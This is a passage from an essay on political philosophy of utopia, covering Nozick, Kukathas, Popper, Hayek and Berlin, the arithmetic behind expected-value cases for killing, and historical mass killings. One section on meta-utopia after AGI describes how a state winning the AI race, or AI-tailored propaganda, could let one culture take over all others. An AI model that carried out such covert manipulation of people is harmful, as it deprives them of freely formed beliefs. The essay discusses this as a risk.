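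Nozick recognized that it is fairer to tell someone not to join a community than to tell them to leave, because a person who has lived somewhere for thirty years has formed attachments there. He suggested that new members sign an agreement entitling them to compensation if the community later changes its character. Children sign no such agreement, and Nozick thought that somebody must make sure they learn about other ways of life. Their parents might regard that knowledge as corrupting, and he did not resolve this conflict.

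The central authority would also protect communities from one another. It would stop one from invading another or seizing its property, and would settle disputes between them. Its role is clear in an armed raid, but less clear when a village refuses vaccination and spreads measles to the next valley, or dams a shared river. Whether the dam is theft depends on who owned the water, and Bader points out that the utopian argument includes no theory of property that could settle this.

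The same authority would enforce the right to leave. In an endnote, Nozick quotes a dilemma from a book on federalism. If a federal government may use force against its member states, a determined government can turn the federation into a centralized state. If it may not, determined states can ignore the rules. A federal government can even use its power to stop people from leaving, as the United States did under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, which required federal marshals to arrest people who had escaped from slavery in the South and help return them. Nozick said he had nothing special to add to the usual remedies, such as checks and balances.

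### Kukathas's archipelago

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas trusts central authorities less than Nozick did. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a free society as a group of islands, with competing and overlapping jurisdictions instead of a hierarchy. Many liberals want to give minority cultures special rights, on condition that they respect their members' freedoms. Kukathas rejects both the special rights and the condition, as Norton (2021) explains in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, a review first printed in 2003. He would let groups be as illiberal as they like towards members who are free to leave.

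Children are the hardest case for this view as well. In *Two constructions of libertarianism*, Kukathas (2009) says that libertarians have to choose between two societies. In the "Union of Liberty", a central authority holds every community to strict standards of voluntariness, partly because children will be born into them, and it may suppress moral traditions it dislikes. In the "Federation of Liberty", communities govern themselves, but it could be that none of them values liberty, and some might even allow slavery. Kukathas considers the Federation arguably the better of the two. The libertarian philosopher J. C. Lester replies that such a society is not libertarian at all, and that Kukathas reaches his dilemma only because he has no theory of what liberty is.

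Kukathas's main defence is that states have often done harm when they intervened. A Texas case partly supports him. In April 2008 officials took more than 400 children from a polygamous sect's ranch after a telephone call that was probably a hoax. Within two months the state's supreme court held that the officials had not justified removing all the children, and they went home. But in 2011 a jury convicted the sect's leader, Warren Jeffs, of sexually assaulting two girls he had taken as "wives", one of them a 12-year-old whom no right of exit could have protected. Norton favours a narrow rule under which the state steps in for particular children in danger, for example when parents refuse them medical care. That rule would have covered the two girls without justifying the removal of all the others.

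### Whether the framework is itself a blueprint

Nozick wanted the framework to permanently forbid forcing anyone into a community. He left the other details open, and even suggested that different parts of a country could try slightly different frameworks. Popper's objections to detailed plans therefore have little force against the framework once it exists. They apply more strongly to the transition, because a country with public schools, pensions and hospitals would have to close them or hand them over to communities, which would change most of its institutions at once. Nozick did not discuss how to do this.

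Nozick distinguished three kinds of utopian. Existential utopians want their kind of community to exist for those who choose it. Missionary utopians hope to persuade everyone to join. Imperialistic utopians are willing to use force, and they will reject the framework as long as anyone disagrees with them. They would still have to live under it, and the philosopher Mark Fowler objected that a minimal state forces its own ideals on them.

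Bader answers that the framework bans only imperialist behaviour, so imperialists may still run their own community as they please. He grants that they would prefer a different framework, but some people would prefer a different one under any arrangement. In principle, everyone can have the community they want for themselves at the same time, but wishes about how other people live conflict too often for all of them to be met.

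This shows that some imposition is unavoidable and that Nozick's version leaves people a great deal of freedom, but it doesn't show that only wishes about one's own community should count. A person who wants to live in a country where no child goes hungry has a wish about other people's communities, but is hardly an imperialist. Under the framework, that wish is to be pursued by persuasion and charity, though many people would call it a political ideal like any other.

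### Meta-utopia after AGI

Nozick called his proposal a "meta-utopia", a setting in which people can try out utopias. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (Ramsahoye, 2026) revives the idea for a world with AGI and examines what could destroy such a setting. The answer depends on two variables. Cultural integrity is how well a community keeps its identity as members come and go and new generations grow up. Membrane permeability is how easily people and ideas cross its borders.

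| | Closed borders | Open borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Cultures keep their identity** | Enclosure: each community locks its members in | Meta-utopia: many cultures, free movement |
| **Cultures lose their identity** | Collapse: communities stagnate and no new ones form | Takeover: one culture replaces all the others |

Ramsahoye describes three ways a takeover could happen. Ideas that spread well could crowd out the rest without anyone intending it, a state that wins the race to build advanced AI could impose its culture, or everyone could adopt the same utopia. AI could make the first two easier by tailoring propaganda to each person so well that people feel they changed their minds voluntarily. This is a problem for Nozick, who welcomed missionaries and banned only force.

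Communities could respond by filtering what their members read and whom they meet. In one section, Aaron Aggarwal calls the result the "symmetry problem", because the filter that keeps propaganda out also keeps members from learning about other ways to live. Communities can avoid both dangers only if they can block manipulation and let honest persuasion through. The article leaves open whether they can, so it has not shown that a civilization could stay in the top right-hand corner of the table.

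Ramsahoye's remedies include a democratic world federation, legal protection for leaving and for founding new communities, and a parliament of AI representatives that speak for each culture. The federation would limit the spread of expansionist cultures, and might have to exclude or even eliminate them if defences against their influence failed. It could also intervene non-violently against regimes that trap their members. These powers are much larger than those Nozick gave his central authority, and Ramsahoye does not explain who would decide which cultures are too expansionist or what would restrain the federation itself. Ramsahoye recommends a middle path between leaving cultures alone and imposing one on them, but says the article leaves this path "underspecified".

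Ramsahoye also disagrees with Nozick about the framework's purpose. Ramsahoye considers it a lesser moral catastrophe if the communities are never narrowed down to the most morally advanced, whereas Nozick would have been satisfied if everyone lived where they most wanted to. Ranking communities by moral progress requires a standard that applies to all of them, and Ramsahoye neither supplies one nor answers the pluralist's doubt that such a standard exists.

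Its most disturbing prediction is that states might use AI to produce citizens whose values already fit. Open borders would not help these citizens, because they would not want to leave. Nozick stipulated that his thought experiment excluded such contented slaves, but real states are not bound by that stipulation. Bader had already noticed that a community of brainwashed people passes Nozick's test for a utopia.

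## The argument that ideal ends lead to coercion

Nozick's framework stops utopians from using force on anyone outside their own community. Popper, Hayek and Berlin thought that even well-meaning utopians would end up needing force. They gave different reasons, so a reply to one often doesn't answer the other two.

### Holding to one aim

In *Utopia and Violence*, Popper argued roughly as follows:

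1. Science cannot settle what the ideal society is, so argument cannot always resolve a dispute between people with rival ideals.
2. Utopians need a definite aim before they can act, so they must win over their rivals or crush them.
3. An ideal society takes a long time to build, and people's ideas are likely to change while society is changing around them.
4. If the aim changes partway, the steps already taken may lead away from the new one.
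5. Utopians therefore have to keep the aim fixed by suppressing criticism and, as far as possible, all memory of other ideals.

Disagreement about ultimate ends does not by itself produce violence. People in every free country disagree about them, and a parliament can vote on the death penalty although nobody can prove either side right. The losers put up with the result partly because they can try again later, but Popper's utopian cannot allow them that chance. Suppose a blueprint takes sixty years to carry out, with an election every five years, and its supporters have a 90 per cent chance of winning each one. Their chance of winning all twelve is only 28 per cent (0.9¹²), so if they must win every time to complete the blueprint, they have a strong reason to stop holding elections.

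Popper's argument therefore depends mainly on the premise that the aim must never change. People can sometimes keep an aim constant by persuasion alone. American campaigners for women's suffrage kept the same aim from 1848 to 1920 by recruiting new members, although almost nobody who signed their first declaration lived to see them win. But they had to agree on only one reform and did not have to stay in power, while a blueprint for a whole society requires agreement on far more. Popper's conclusion is also slightly weaker than it sounds, because he counted propaganda as a kind of violence.

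### A ranking nobody has agreed

Hayek's argument in *The Road to Serfdom* does not require a perfect society or a sixty-year project. It applies to any government that tries to direct a whole economy by a single plan:

1. The plan has to choose between different people's needs, such as more milk for children and better wages for farm workers.
2. To make all these choices, the planners need a ranking of everyone's needs, which Hayek called a "complete ethical code".
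3. No such code exists, because people in a free society have never had to agree on one.
4. Parliament therefore cannot agree on a plan and hands the task to experts, who impose their own ranking.
5. Making everyone serve that ranking takes enormous power and some cruelty, so ruthless people rise to the top.

A parliament can fail to agree on an economic plan even when every member wants one. Suppose 100 members are split evenly among five plans, and each member would rather have no plan than any of the other four. Parliament would then reject every plan by 80 votes to 20. Members cannot solve this by combining pieces of each plan, because the parts of an economic plan have to fit together. Hayek compared them to people who commit themselves to a journey together before agreeing where to go.

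The idea that parliament would hand over its powers was plausible. In 1932 Harold Laski, a leading British socialist, proposed that a Labour government should limit the House of Commons to airing grievances and discussing general principles. He also asked whether such a government could risk letting the next election undo its work. The sociologist Karl Mannheim was more hopeful, and argued that a parliament able to supervise a few controls could supervise many. Hayek replied that parliament can supervise officials only if it has told them what to aim at. If it delegated the plan because it could not agree on an aim, it can only accept or reject the plan as a whole.

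Hayek gave several reasons why the worst people would rise to power. One was that educated people's views differ too much for them to form a large, united party, so a dictator has to rely on the gullible and on a shared hatred of some enemy. The claim about education is doubtful, since eight of the fifteen officials at the Wannsee Conference of 1942, which coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, had doctorates.

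His point about promotion is better. Suppose 100 of 1,000 junior officials are willing to be cruel, and each round of promotion advances half of them but only a tenth of the rest. After three rounds, about twelve of those willing to be cruel remain, and about one of the others. Nobody has to intend this result, but it follows only if the plan gives officials cruel work to do.

Hayek's argument depends on the plan covering nearly everything. If the government runs only the railways, parliament has to agree only about railways. But Benzecry, Jensen and Smith explain in *The Socialists' Hypotheses and The Road to Serfdom* that many of the socialists Hayek was answering wanted the government to control key industries in order to protect democracy from big business. Hayek answered that a planning board would have far more power than all the companies it replaced, because companies compete and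 people can leave one for another. That is a good answer where companies compete, but not in a town with one employer.

### Final solutions and true selves

Berlin was more interested in the beliefs that make coercion seem justified. Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, which he republished in 1969, blames one belief above all for the slaughter of individuals in the name of great ideals. It is the monist belief that there is a "final solution" to conflicts between values. The argument has three steps:

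1. People can reach a perfect society if they do what is necessary.
2. A perfect society would be worth any price.
3. So rulers may do whatever is necessary to reach it.

In a short message from 1994, reprinted in The Great Ideas (2022), Berlin wrote that people who are truly convinced an ideal society can be reached must believe that "no price can be too high" and that only stupid or malevolent people could resist.

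His other argument concerns two meanings of liberty. Negative liberty is the absence of interference by other people, while positive liberty is being in control of yourself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* compares negative liberty to the number of doors open to you and positive liberty to going through the right doors for the right reasons. A compulsive gambler whom nobody stops has negative liberty but lacks positive liberty. Berlin thought rulers could abuse this idea by reasoning that:

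1. People are free when their rational or "true" self is in control.
2. We know what their true selves want, even if they deny it.
3. So when we force them to do it, we make them free.

Berlin accepted that a government may sometimes coerce people for the sake of justice or public health, but he objected to the further claim that they have really chosen what the government forces on them. Suppose a state makes an unwilling man dig a canal. A ruler who thinks the canal is worth it must still weigh the man's lost freedom against the benefit, unless the ruler believes that the man's true self chose to dig. A ruler who also believes that the coercion will help create a perfect society will see its benefit as unlimited.

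Berlin admitted that rulers could twist negative liberty too, by claiming that only the true self has a right to be left alone. He also credited positive liberty with inspiring some of the most just movements of his time. The dangerous premise is therefore that rulers know what people want better than the people themselves do, and someone can value self-mastery without believing that.

### A million deaths for a trillion lives

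Berlin was writing about people who are certain, but a utopian who thinks success unlikely can also justify killing, by calculating expected value. Suppose an ideal society would give a trillion people good lives, and a campaign of killing would raise the chance of achieving it from zero to one in a million. The expected gain is a million good lives (10¹² × 10⁻⁶). Anyone who gives a life created the same weight as a life taken seems bound to accept up to a million deaths. If the society would give a quadrillion people good lives, the limit would be a billion deaths.

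A planner who agreed with Berlin that values conflict could still do this calculation, because a trillion lives can be good without the society being perfect.

One reply is that people have rights that no calculation can override. Hayek held that ordinary morality forbids some kinds of action, such as torture, however good the purpose. Berlin wrote of frontiers that nobody may cross, for example by punishing people without trial, and Popper refused to balance one person's misery against another's happiness. However, many people think it would be right to kill one innocent person if that were the only way to save a million. If a right can be overridden when the expected gain is a thousand times the loss, saving a million people would still justify killing 1,000, and a larger ideal would justify killing more. To rule out killing for an ideal completely, the right must be absolute, or at least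 must never be overridden for the sake of people who may never exist. Absolute rights are awkward for Berlin, who thought that liberty in general has to be weighed against other values. He defended a minimum of inviolable rights by arguing that respect for them is part of what we mean by a normal human being.

Killing is also unlikely to help. The only point in its favour would be an increase in the chance of success. If the chance is one in a million either way, the killing gains nothing. If the killing lowers the chance by one in ten million, the expected loss is another 100,000 lives on top of the people killed. Popper and Hayek give reasons to expect that killing would lower the chance. Frightened people do not report mistakes, and officials who were promoted for cruelty are unlikely to build a good society.

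Planners should also distrust their own estimates. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in a billion, and at one in a billion the expected gain would fall to a thousand lives. Estimates that lead to killing also tend to be too high, as when a hundred movements estimate their chances and only the most confident one acts.

Distrusting the estimate is not enough to rule out the killing, because a planner who thinks it has an even chance of being worthless can halve the expected gain and still justify 500,000 deaths. But the planner must also consider that killing might ruin a chance the ideal would otherwise have had. If that harm is as likely and as large as the hoped-for benefit, the two cancel out, leaving only the deaths. People who know how easily they could get this calculation wrong therefore have a reason to treat the ban on killing as fixed,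 even if they believe that only consequences matter.

### Utopians who accept elections

Popper's argument largely doesn't apply to a utopian party that holds regular elections, tolerates its critics and lets people leave, because voters can change the party's aim. Such a party will probably never carry out its whole blueprint, but it still counts as utopian by his 1947 definition, so the definition is broader than the argument.

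Elections are a weaker answer to Hayek if a party wants to plan the whole economy, because the winner would still have to rank the needs of everyone who had voted for a different plan. The right to leave is a stronger answer, because Hayek saw no reason why people who preferred complete security and army-like discipline should not live that way in part of a free society, as long as they didn't demand it of everybody else.

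Berlin would add that a democracy can oppress a minority and still be democratic, so the party also needs to accept rights that no majority can remove. A party that met all these conditions and left most of the economy unplanned would escape all three arguments, but it would have to accept that its ideal might lose.

A utopian project can lead to violence even when its leaders accept elections. Salvador Allende, a Marxist, became president of Chile in 1970 and promised to reach socialism by constitutional means. Opposition parties and newspapers kept operating, although opponents accused him of using old decrees to bypass Congress. Most of the violence came from the project's opponents. The army overthrew Allende in 1973, and the dictatorship that followed killed more than 3,000 people.

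### Kateb on ends and means

In *Utopia and Its Enemies* (1963), the American political theorist George Kateb separated the objection to violent means from objections to utopian society. Neumann and Kline (1971), in *Utopia and its Enemies by George Kateb*, quote his list of what revolution involves, which includes terrorism, treachery, lying and the taking of life. If utopians could succeed only by such means, that would be a reason not to attempt a revolution, but it would not show that the society they wanted was bad. People could still move towards that society peacefully or use it to criticize their own.

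Utopians are evidently not the only people who will accept coercion for an end they value, since defending an existing society takes force too. In one week of May 1871, the French army killed at least 6,000 people while retaking Paris from the Commune, the city's revolutionary government. Widmer (1981), in *Utopia and Liberty*, accuses Popper and other critics of revolution of a "most peculiar calculus", because some established orders have caused more tyranny and death than revolutionary regimes. Hayek told a Chilean newspaper in 1981 that he preferred a liberal dictator to a democratic government without liberalism.

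A comparison of the two kinds of violence also has to account for the revolution's chance of success. Suppose a regime kills 1,000 people a year and a revolution would kill 50,000. If the revolution were certain to end the regime's killing, it would take fifty years to save as many people as it had killed. With a one in four chance of success, the expected number saved would take 200 years to reach 50,000. Violence by the existing order can justify resistance, but it does much less to justify a revolution that is unlikely to succeed.

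Lyman Tower Sargent, a scholar of utopianism, also accepts that utopias can be dangerous. *In Defense of Utopia* argues that the danger usually comes when ideology distorts people's hopes for a better life or powerful people exploit those hopes. This is close to Hayek's view that concentrated power attracts the wrong people, but Sargent concludes that we should keep utopias while watching those in power.

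### Whether welfare states became tyrannies

Critics of *The Road to Serfdom*, including the economist Paul Samuelson, read it as predicting that welfare states would become tyrannies. On that reading, the prediction was wrong. Swedish public spending passed 60 per cent of national output in the early 1990s, and Swedes continued to vote governments out of office.

In the book itself, Hayek accepted a minimum income and thought the state could help organize insurance against sickness and accidents without endangering freedom. He objected to guaranteeing particular groups the incomes they were used to. If wages could not fall in a declining trade or rise in a growing one, he argued, people would have no reason to move between them, and the government would have to order them to. Caldwell concludes in *Hayek on Socialism and on the Welfare State* that the book's target was socialist central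 planning, and that Hayek turned to the welfare state only in later books and in more measured terms.

Caldwell is right about the main target, but parts of the book also apply to ordinary democracies. Hayek claimed that when a state directly controls more than half the national income, it indirectly controls almost the whole economy. French public spending has been above half of national output for decades without that result. Much of it goes on pensions, which pensioners spend as they like, so a government can spend money without controlling what people do with it. Hayek also warned that policies "now followed everywhere", which protected the income of one group after another, were leading people to value security above freedom.

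Britain was the obvious test of Hayek's argument. The Labour government of 1945 to 1951 nationalized the coal mines and railways, and in 1947 it gave itself the power to direct workers into jobs, which it hardly ever used and gave up in 1950. In his 1956 foreword, which the blog post *Hayek's Prefaces to Road to Serfdom* (2013) reproduces, Hayek accepted that six years of socialist government had produced nothing resembling a totalitarian state. He replied that the most important change was in people's character and might take one or two generations. Two generations later, Britain was still a democracy and had sold off most of its nationalized industries.

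Hayek had a better defence in the book, where he wrote that a democratic planner must eventually take dictatorial powers or abandon the plan. Labour's retreat fits this claim. But if governments can abandon their plans, planning need not end in tyranny. The evidence that planning ever causes tyranny is also weaker than it looks. The Soviet Union combined central planning with dictatorship, but the Bolsheviks had closed the elected Constituent Assembly in January 1918, ten years before the first five-year plan. No established democracy has kept to a comprehensive plan in peacetime for long enough to test whether planning would end its freedom.

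## Whether utopian ideology caused twentieth-century mass killing

Popper, Hayek and Berlin gave reasons to expect that people who pursue an ideal society will end up using force. Whether utopian ideas explain the mass killings of the twentieth century is a separate question, because governments also kill to win wars, take land or stay in power. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, cites estimates that between 80 million and 200 million people have died in mass killings since 1900, compared with 34 million soldiers who died in battle in the twentieth century.

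The strong form of the claim is that utopian ideas were the main cause of the killing, and that without them most of the victims of Stalin, Mao and Pol Pot would have lived, even under equally ruthless dictators facing the same crises. The weak form is that utopian ideas contributed, making killing more likely or more extensive when leaders also had unchecked power and felt threatened. If the strong form is true, utopian regimes should kill far more people than similar regimes without utopian aims, and they should mainly kill people who stand in the way of the new society, whether or not those people threaten the rulers. The weak form allows for many exceptions, but if it is true, some killings should be hard to explain without the ideal.

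### The case for a utopian cause

The Israeli historian Jacob Talmon looked for the origin of the killing in eighteenth-century France. In *The Origins of Totalitarian Democracy* (1952), he distinguished liberal democrats, who treat politics as trial and error, from "totalitarian" democrats, who believe that politics has a single true answer. People who believe this will suspect their opponents of being corrupt, because they expect any honest person to agree with them. Talmon found the belief in Rousseau, in Robespierre's Jacobins and in Gracchus Babeuf, who plotted a communist revolt in 1796, and he thought Soviet communism had inherited it. He showed that the idea came before the killing, which is necessary for it to have been a cause. But the Jacobins' Terror of 1793–4 coincided with a foreign invasion and a civil war, so it is hard to tell how much of the violence the idea caused.

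Hannah Arendt put less weight on the ideal. In "Ideology and Terror", a 1953 essay that she later added to *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, she argued that Nazis and Stalinists thought they were carrying out a law of nature or history. On this view, some races were unfit and some classes were dying, so killing their members only sped up an inevitable process. Arendt noticed that terror grew worse after these regimes had crushed their real opponents. In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet secret police executed about 680,000 people, although Stalin had already defeated his rivals and broken the peasants' resistance. This is good evidence against the view that dictators kill only people who threaten them. However, Popper called belief in such a law historicism, and people can hold it without having a blueprint for an ideal society.

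In *A Century of Genocide* (2003), the historian Eric Weitz compared the Soviet Union under Lenin and Stalin, Nazi Germany, Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, and the Serb nationalists of the 1990s. All four promised a purified society, sorted people into categories such as race and nation, and drew many ordinary people into the violence. They did most of their killing during wars or upheavals, so the comparison supports the weak form of the claim better than the strong one. Like Scott, who chose state projects that had failed, Weitz chose regimes that had killed, so he could not show how often similar aims do not lead to mass killing.

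John Gray, the critic of liberal pluralism, argued in *Black Mass* (2007) that modern revolutionaries inherited the early Christian hope that a final catastrophe will end history and cleanse the world. He applied this to the Jacobins, the Bolsheviks and the Nazis, and to the Americans who expected the 2003 invasion of Iraq to create a democracy. But an inheritance shared by so many movements cannot explain why only some of them killed on a huge scale. The Shakers, for example, a Christian sect who held all their property in common, believed that the Second Coming had already begun, yet they were pacifists.

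### Popper on Plato and Hegel

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, Popper called Hegel the "missing link" between Plato and modern totalitarianism. The philosopher Walter Kaufmann objected in *The Hegel Myth and Its Method* (1959) that Popper had relied largely on a student anthology that contained no complete work by Hegel. Popper had also joined sentences from different places into what Kaufmann called "quilt quotations". The first consists of eight fragments, all from one of Hegel's students and none published by Hegel himself. To connect Hegel with the Nazis, Popper quoted recent German writers, mostly from another critic's book, without checking whether they had read Hegel.

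The Nazis rarely cited Hegel and usually disapproved of him when they did. Alfred Rosenberg, the party's official philosopher, mentioned him twice in a best-selling book and denounced him both times. Hegel also insisted on equal civil rights for Jews. J. F. Fries, whom Popper considered a better man than Hegel, called for the "extermination" of Jewry in an 1816 pamphlet.

The link to Plato is slightly stronger. Rosenberg praised Plato for wanting to save his people "on a racial basis", and Hans Günther, the Nazis' leading writer on race, published a book about Plato in 1928. But they could have quoted Plato to dignify policies they had already chosen. Most Plato scholars also reject Popper's reading. Kierstead (2019), in *Karl Popper’s The Open Society and its Enemies, and its Enemies*, quotes Popper's 1950 admission that some of the criticism in *The Open Society* was harsher than he could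 wish.

Kaufmann conceded that Hegel's influence on the Nazis might not matter to Popper's central argument. He was right, since a method can be dangerous no matter who invented it. But a historian who says that ideas caused killing has to show that the killers held those ideas and acted on them. This is much easier to show for Marx's ideas, because Soviet and Chinese leaders read and quoted him and had his work taught in schools.

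### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to rapidly raise China's output of grain and steel. Officials organized peasants into communes, fed them in communal kitchens and banned private stores of grain. That August, the Party declared in a resolution that communism was no longer a remote prospect. Estimates of deaths in the famine of 1959–61 range from 16.5 million to 45 million. Because most of the victims starved as a result of policies that nobody had designed to kill them, the famine can be used to test whether utopian projects cause mass death, but not whether utopians choose to kill.

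Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, used data from 19 provinces to investigate why so many people starved when there was enough food. After the state had taken its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person per day, nearly three times the 804 they calculated that people needed to survive. Some places must therefore have had far less than others. Death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more grain per person, but only in the famine years.

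Meng and colleagues' explanation is that the government set each region's grain quota in advance, based on past harvests, and could not easily change it when a harvest was poor. It also took a larger share from regions it expected to produce more. Suppose each person needs 200 kilograms of grain a year. A rich district that usually grows 400 kilograms per person has a quota of 200, and a poor one that usually grows 250 has a quota of 50. If both harvests fall by a fifth, the rich district grows 320 and keeps 120, while the poor one grows 200 and keeps 150. They estimate that this rule accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths. Differences in how zealously regions carried out the Great Leap Forward did not explain the pattern.

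Officials' ambitions may also have mattered. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces led by full members of the Party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who had more to gain from promotion. The alternates' excess procurement was about 3 per cent higher, which meant about 1.1 more deaths per 1,000 people. Kung and Chen attributed this to career incentives rather than ideology, and calculated that political rank alone explained 16.83 per cent of the excess death rate. These figures are no longer safe to use, because the editors warned in the American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) that errors may make the article's core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014), in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, found that the gap in grain procurement between officials just either side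 of the line dividing full from alternate members was three times the average gap. That supports the explanation, though it comes from one of the same researchers.

Fear is a better-supported explanation than ambition. In 1957 and 1958 the Chinese Communist Party punished nearly half a million people as "rightists", many of them officials who had criticized its policies. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) uses counts of the victims in about 1,400 counties. In a county with 226 victims (the 75th percentile), the state was 11 percentage points more likely to leave peasants with less than a minimum ration than in a county with 55 (the 25th percentile). The predicted death rate in a famine year was 28 per 1,000 instead of 26, a small difference compared with the famine as a whole. Officials in heavily purged counties were more likely to report inflated harvests, and the state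 raised quotas to match. Popper had predicted that officials who silence critics will also stop hearing about real faults.

We cannot subtract these percentages from 100 and attribute the rest to ideology, because one death can have several causes. Either a more flexible quota or a private grain market might have saved the same person. Comparisons between provinces also cannot measure the effect of anything that was the same in all of them. They can help explain why Anhui suffered far more than Jiangxi, but not why China had a Great Leap at all. Utopian hopes are a large part of the reason it did. These hopes also help explain why the state had abolished the grain trade, which left peasants unable to buy food when the state took too much of their grain.

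But these hopes did not make famine inevitable. Meng and colleagues note that the procurement system changed little after the famine, except that the state took a much smaller share of the harvest. Mao launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, so he still wanted to remake society, yet China had no second famine.

### The Soviet Union and Cambodia

Estimates of deaths in the Soviet famine of 1932–3 range from 5 to 10.8 million, including 2.6 to 3.9 million in Ukraine. Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, calculate that Ukraine's 1932 harvest was poor but just large enough to feed its population. The state took nearly half of it, which left rural people with about 0.5 kilograms of grain each per day when they needed nearly 0.8.

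Markevich and colleagues then compared 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Among provinces that had grown the same amount of grain per person, those with a larger share of ethnic Ukrainians had higher death rates, and the government had taken more grain from them. The link between the Ukrainian share of the population and the death rate also held outside Ukraine. The researchers estimate that famine deaths in the three republics would have been 77 per cent lower if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as everyone else.

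A communist blueprint does not easily explain this bias against Ukrainians, because Bolshevik doctrine held all ethnic groups to be equal. Markevich and colleagues suggest that the bias arose because the government wanted to control agriculture, and Ukrainians were the largest group on the most productive land and strongly resisted collective farming. In August 1932 Stalin wrote that the government "could lose Ukraine". The historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft deny any such bias and attribute Ukraine's losses to its poor harvest and its importance as a farming region. On either account, utopian ideas contributed earlier, when the state forced peasants into collective farms, though the state also wanted grain to pay for rapid industrialization.

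Cambodia is the best case for the claim that utopian ideology caused mass killing. The Khmer Rouge emptied Phnom Penh within days of capturing it in April 1975, then abolished money, markets and private property. Their 1976 plan called for three tons of rice per hectare, about three times the usual yield. The demographer Patrick Heuveline estimates that there were between 1.2 million and 2.8 million excess deaths in a country of about 8 million people. The leaders gave security reasons for emptying the capital, but such reasons don't easily explain why they abolished money. Some of the killing had other motives. The Khmer Rouge murdered nearly all the ethnic Vietnamese who had stayed in the country, and in 1978 they killed perhaps 100,000 or more people in the region bordering Vietnam, whom they suspected of disloyalty.

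### Strategy and security

The political scientist Benjamin Valentino argues in *Final Solutions* (2004) that mass killing is usually a strategy that small groups of leaders adopt to achieve their most important aims, remove threats or solve their hardest problems. He defines mass killing as the intentional killing of at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. His cases include Guatemala and Afghanistan, where soldiers killed villagers to deprive guerrillas of support, a motive that doesn't require a vision of an ideal society. Valentino also examined cases without large-scale killing, so his evidence is a better test of causes than a list of atrocities would be.

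Valentino's theory treats mass killing as a strategy, but in the communist cases that strategy still serves a utopian aim. He traces these killings to leaders who wanted to transform society quickly, which meant taking land and livelihoods from millions of people who were bound to resist. His theory therefore counts against explanations based on popular hatred more than against the utopian explanation.

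Leader Maynard rejects the utopian explanation more directly. He argues that people who organize mass killing mostly draw on ordinary ideas about security and take them to extremes. They come to believe that certain civilians are dangerous, guilty of serious crimes and not really members of the community. They also believe that killing them is a tough soldier's duty, that it will bring great benefits and that there is no alternative. Leader Maynard tests this argument on Stalin's repression, the Allied bombing of cities in the Second World War, the massacres in Guatemala and the Rwandan genocide. Of the governments responsible, only Stalin's was trying to build an ideal society. He still considers ideology essential, because leaders with less extreme ideas about security would usually have responded to the same crisis with less violence.

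His theory fits much of the Soviet evidence. In December 1932 the Soviet leadership accused Ukrainian nationalists of sabotaging grain collection and ordered local officials to crush them. The theory can also explain why, as Arendt pointed out, terror grew after the opposition had collapsed, since Stalin seems to have seen spies and traitors everywhere, including in his own army. But utopian projects can create the threats that frighten their leaders. Peasants had much less reason to resist the Soviet state before it took their land. And a leader who expects a perfect society may think the future benefits of killing are unlimited, as Berlin warned. Leader Maynard's account is therefore a serious objection to the strong claim but compatible with the weak one.

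### Killing without a utopia, and utopias without killing

From 1885 to 1908 King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his private property. His agents forced villagers to gather wild rubber, held their wives hostage, and shot or mutilated people when a village missed its quota. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of the loss range from about 1 million people to more than 10 million. Many died of disease and hunger. Leopold ran the Congo for profit, though he claimed to be civilizing it. His agents earned a bonus on the rubber they collected, so they gained by taking too much from people who could not vote them out, as Chinese officials did when they collected grain.

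Many utopians have harmed hardly anyone. Robert Owen's cooperative community at New Harmony, Indiana, opened in 1825 and broke up within about two years, and its members went elsewhere. This is weak evidence, because Owen had no army. A better test is the Indian state of Kerala, where voters elected a communist government in 1957. The national government dismissed it two years later, but communists have won and lost elections there many times since. Kerala's communists drew on Marx, as Mao did, but they lacked the power to close newspapers or cancel elections.

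Cuba shows that even utopians with unchecked power do not always kill on this scale. Fidel Castro's government wanted to create a "new man" who would work without material rewards. It executed and imprisoned opponents, but it killed far fewer people than Valentino's threshold of 50,000. In 1970 it put much of the country's labour into trying to harvest ten million tons of sugar. The harvest reached about 8.5 million tons, the rest of the economy suffered, and Castro publicly admitted the failure. There was no famine, partly because the Soviet Union supported the economy.

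| Case | Utopian aim | Unchecked rulers | Mass death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia, 1975–9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China, 1958–61 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cuba, after 1959 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Congo Free State | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kerala, after 1957 | Yes | No | No |
| New Harmony | Yes | No | No |

Across the six cases, mass death goes with unchecked power more consistently than with utopian aims, but the cases were hand-picked and cannot show how often either leads to it. The Congo case does not refute the strong claim about communist regimes, since different killings can have different main causes. But that claim is convincing only for Cambodia. In China, utopian hopes did much to start the Great Leap, while rigid quotas and frightened officials made its results far worse. In the Soviet Union, the role of the utopian ideal is hard to separate from that of the government's fear of losing control.

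### Whether Nazism was utopian

Weitz and Gray both count the Nazis as utopians. They wanted a racially pure "people's community" with an empire stretching far into the Soviet Union. One version of Generalplan Ost, their plan for eastern Europe, called for removing about 31 million people over some thirty years and settling Germans in their place. This plan comes close to a blueprint in Popper's sense.

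But killing had a different place in the Nazi ideal than in the communist one. Communists promised a society that would eventually be good for everyone, so a believer could ask whether there was a less cruel way to reach it. The Nazis wanted a Europe without Jews, and they murdered about six million of them. They had earlier considered mass deportation, but that too would have excluded Jews from the society they wanted. Popper and Berlin's warning that people may do terrible things for a noble end does not fit this case, because the end itself was evil.

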